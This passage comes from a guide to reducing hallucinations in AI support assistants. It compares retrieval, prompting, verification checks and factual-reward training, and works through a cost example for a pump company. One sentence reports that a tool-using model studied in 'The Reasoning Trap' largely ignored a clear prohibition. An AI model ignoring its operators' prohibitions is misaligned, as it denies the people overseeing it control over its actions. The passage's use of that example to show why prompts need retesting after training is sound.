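The last row matters because companies now release new models every few months. A developer who has trained one model can't transfer the result to its successor, but can keep using a well-kept document collection with any model.

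Delay depends on how many steps must happen in sequence. Suppose a request to the model takes two seconds and a search takes half a second. An answer with retrieval then takes 2.5 seconds. Adding a consistency check, which generates two answers at once and then compares them, brings the total to 4.5 seconds. The four steps of Chain-of-Verification must run one after another, so they take 8.5 seconds including the search. Reasoning models can take much longer for each step.

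A developer can save money by using expensive checks only on the risky answers. Cherif designed a system that sent 40% of questions to a cheap classifier, which needed no extra requests to the language model, and the rest to methods that needed five. This cut the average from five extra requests per question to three, but detection became somewhat worse, with the estimated AUROC falling from 0.688 to 0.634.

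### How the remedies affect each other

The gain from combining two remedies is not the sum of their separate gains. In the comparison by Wei and colleagues, retrieval alone raised Llama's net score by 4.5 points and the factual reward alone raised it by 31.4. Using both raised it by 46.5, more than the sum of 35.9. For Qwen, the separate gains were 30.8 and 44.4, but using both added 61.8, less than the sum of 75.2.

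The difference probably comes from how well each model used documents before training. Retrieval alone gave Llama more right answers but no fewer wrong ones, so Llama evidently had much to learn about using sources, which training with documents in the context could teach it. Qwen already gained a lot from retrieval, and training could also have prevented many of the errors that retrieval corrected. A developer therefore can't predict the result of combining remedies by testing each one separately.

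Prompting can affect how well retrieval works. *Rethinking Hallucinations* (2026) reports that rewording a question changes which documents the search returns, which may change the answer. With retrieval, a model got many questions right under only some wordings, where previously it had got them wrong under every wording. A test with only one wording per question makes this improvement look more reliable than it is.

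The same finding suggests a way to make retrieval safer. Comparing answers can expose an error that appears only with some wordings of a question, though not a falsehood that the model repeats every time. The pump company could search separately with two wordings of a question, answer each from the passages found for it, and abstain or ask a person if the answers disagree. Using a single search for both answers would hide any difference the wording makes to the search results.

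Instructions can also limit the harm when the search fails. A model is more likely to guess when it has a related but insufficient passage, so a prompt that worked well enough at getting it to abstain without retrieval may need stronger wording once retrieval is added. The prompt could tell the model to quote the sentence that contains the answer before answering, and to abstain if there isn't one. Software can then check that the quoted sentence appears in the passages.

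Training can make such instructions more or less effective. InstructGPT was better than GPT-3 at following an instruction to decline when unsure, while the tool-using model in *The Reasoning Trap* largely ignored a clear prohibition. A prompt that worked before training therefore needs retesting afterward.

### Systems that combine all three

WebGPT, which Reiichiro Nakano and colleagues at OpenAI introduced in 2021, was an early system that combined retrieval with feedback training. It was a version of GPT-3 that could search the web, open pages and save quotations. The researchers trained it to imitate people doing this, then trained a reward model on comparisons between its answers. The best version wrote 64 answers to each question and kept the one with the highest reward. Raters preferred its answers to those of the human demonstrators 56% of the time.

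The quotations helped the raters as well as the readers. A rater who doesn't know the answer to a question can still check whether a quotation supports the model's answer, so retrieval made the ratings a better guide to accuracy. Raters could still fail to notice that a source was unreliable or that the model had left out an important fact.

GopherCite, built by Jacob Menick and colleagues at DeepMind in 2022, had to support each answer with an exact quotation from a page found through Google. People judged its answers both plausible and supported for 80% of a set of factual questions and 67% of a set of open-ended ones. When the system declined to answer the third of questions with the lowest reward-model scores, these figures rose to 90% and 80%. A supported answer could still be false, as when GopherCite was asked what drinking Red Bull gives you and answered "wings", quoting the slogan.

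TruthRL with retrieval is a more recent combination of the three remedies. Its instructions permit abstention, its context contains documents (up to 50 web pages per question on CRAG), and its training penalises wrong answers more than abstentions. It replaces the human raters with a model that compares each answer with a known one, which is cheaper but restricts training to questions with known answers. It is also simpler than WebGPT in that software uses the customer's question as the search query, so the answering model never decides what to look up.

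Wei and colleagues also trained the larger Llama 3.3 70B. Its wrong answers fell from 28.6% to 21.0%, while its right answers stayed at about 51%. GPT-5 got about 65% right and 28% wrong on the same questions. The trained Llama model is the better choice only if a wrong answer does more than about twice as much harm as a right answer does good. For many companies, switching to a stronger model may be a better first step than training a weaker one.

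### A worked choice for 100 errors

Suppose the pump company tests its assistant, which already searches a small collection of manuals, on 1,000 questions. The assistant answers 870 correctly, abstains on 30 and gets 100 wrong. The company attributes 45 of the errors to missing facts, 25 to guesses on questions its documents don't cover, 15 to misread sources, 10 to false premises and 5 to bad sources. All the numbers in this example are illustrative.

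The table tracks the errors through five changes. The last column is again based on a right answer saving a $5 support call and a wrong one costing $45. It excludes the cost of the changes.

| After this change | Missing facts | Guesses | Misread | False premises | Bad sources | Total wrong | Right | Abstained | Value per 1,000 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 45 | 25 | 15 | 10 | 5 | 100 | 870 | 30 | −$150 |
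| 1. Correct the sources | 45 | 25 | 15 | 10 | 0 | 95 | 875 | 30 | $100 |
| 2. Extend retrieval | 5 | 31 | 17 | 10 | 0 | 63 | 923 | 14 | $1,780 |
| 3. Revise the prompt | 3 | 15 | 17 | 7 | 0 | 42 | 914 | 44 | $2,680 |
| 4. Add checks | 3 | 15 | 8 | 3 | 0 | 29 | 917 | 54 | $3,280 |
| 5. Train with a factual reward | 1 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 12 | 912 | 76 | $4,020 |

The company corrects the sources first, although this fixes only five errors, because it takes little work and because improving the search while the old manuals remain would spread their mistakes to more answers. It then reruns every question that depends on a changed document and confirms that the answer key uses the new terms.

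Missing facts are the largest group, so the company next adds the missing manuals and improves the search. The search now finds the right passage for 40 of the 45 questions. The model reads 38 of those passages correctly, and the other two questions move to the misread-source group. The new documents also let the assistant answer 10 questions on which it used to abstain, but lead it to guess wrongly on 6 more. The company should measure how often the right passage reaches the model, and separately how often the model abstains when no passage has the answer.

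The revised prompt states the consequences of an error, permits abstention and asks the model to correct false assumptions. With it, the model abstains in half of the remaining 36 cases of guesses and missing facts and corrects three false premises, but it also abstains unnecessarily 12 times. The company could have added a simple version on the first day, since that takes minutes, but it would have had to revise the wording once the new documents changed how often the model guessed. This stage is also the time to rerun the false-premise questions with different phrasings.

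In the fourth step, one check compares each claim with the passages, and another rewrites questions to remove the customer's assumption before the model answers. The checks correct nine errors and withhold four more, but they also withhold six right answers. If they cost three cents per question, they add $30 in costs and return $600 per 1,000 questions. The company also needs to measure the delay, because customers may give up waiting.

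Training comes last because it is the hardest step to undo and needs the most preparation. In this example, it adds a benefit of $740 per 1,000 questions. If collecting the data and running the training cost $20,000, the company would recover this after about 27,000 questions, which takes less than three months at 10,000 questions a month. A company with 500 questions a month would need four and a half years. It should stop after the fourth step, because it would almost certainly have changed models by then.

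Training can change almost anything about the model, so the company should repeat the whole test afterwards, including the abstention thresholds and the consistency checks. It should also save a copy of the model from each stage, because further training can make the model worse. When Wei and colleagues trained Llama in several rounds of DPO, wrong answers fell to 31.7% after the third round but rose to 42.8% after the fourth, which undid much of the improvement.

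The company shouldn't use the same 1,000 questions for every decision, because it would gradually fit the system to them. It can set aside several hundred questions at the start and use them only for the final test. Fine-tuning looked about eight times worse on new prompts than on the training prompts for DeepSeek-Coder, which shows how misleading a familiar test can be.

The order of fixes depends on which errors are most common. If 60 of the 100 errors were guesses and only 10 came from missing facts, changing the prompt should come before adding documents. If most errors came from misreading sources, a better model or fewer passages would be worth trying before either.

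### When people still need to review answers

After all five changes, 12 of the assistant's 924 answers are wrong, or about 1.3%. Suppose an employee can review an answer for $2 and catches every error. Review is worthwhile when an error would cost more than about $150 ($2 divided by 1.3%). Review would be wasteful for most questions about warranty length, but sensible before the company rejects a claim for a $3,000 pump. If employees caught only half of the errors, the threshold would double to about $300.

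Some answers need review regardless of the average, such as instructions for electrical repairs, because a mistake could injure someone and a refund calculation doesn't include that harm. The company should also send a question to a person when its documents disagree, when two wordings of the question get conflicting answers, or when a customer keeps disputing a term. These are signs of a problem that the assistant can't reliably resolve.

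Other errors, such as a wrong warranty term in a new manual, trigger no warning. Employees therefore need to check new documents before adding them to the collection, and compare a random sample of ordinary answers with the original warranty terms.
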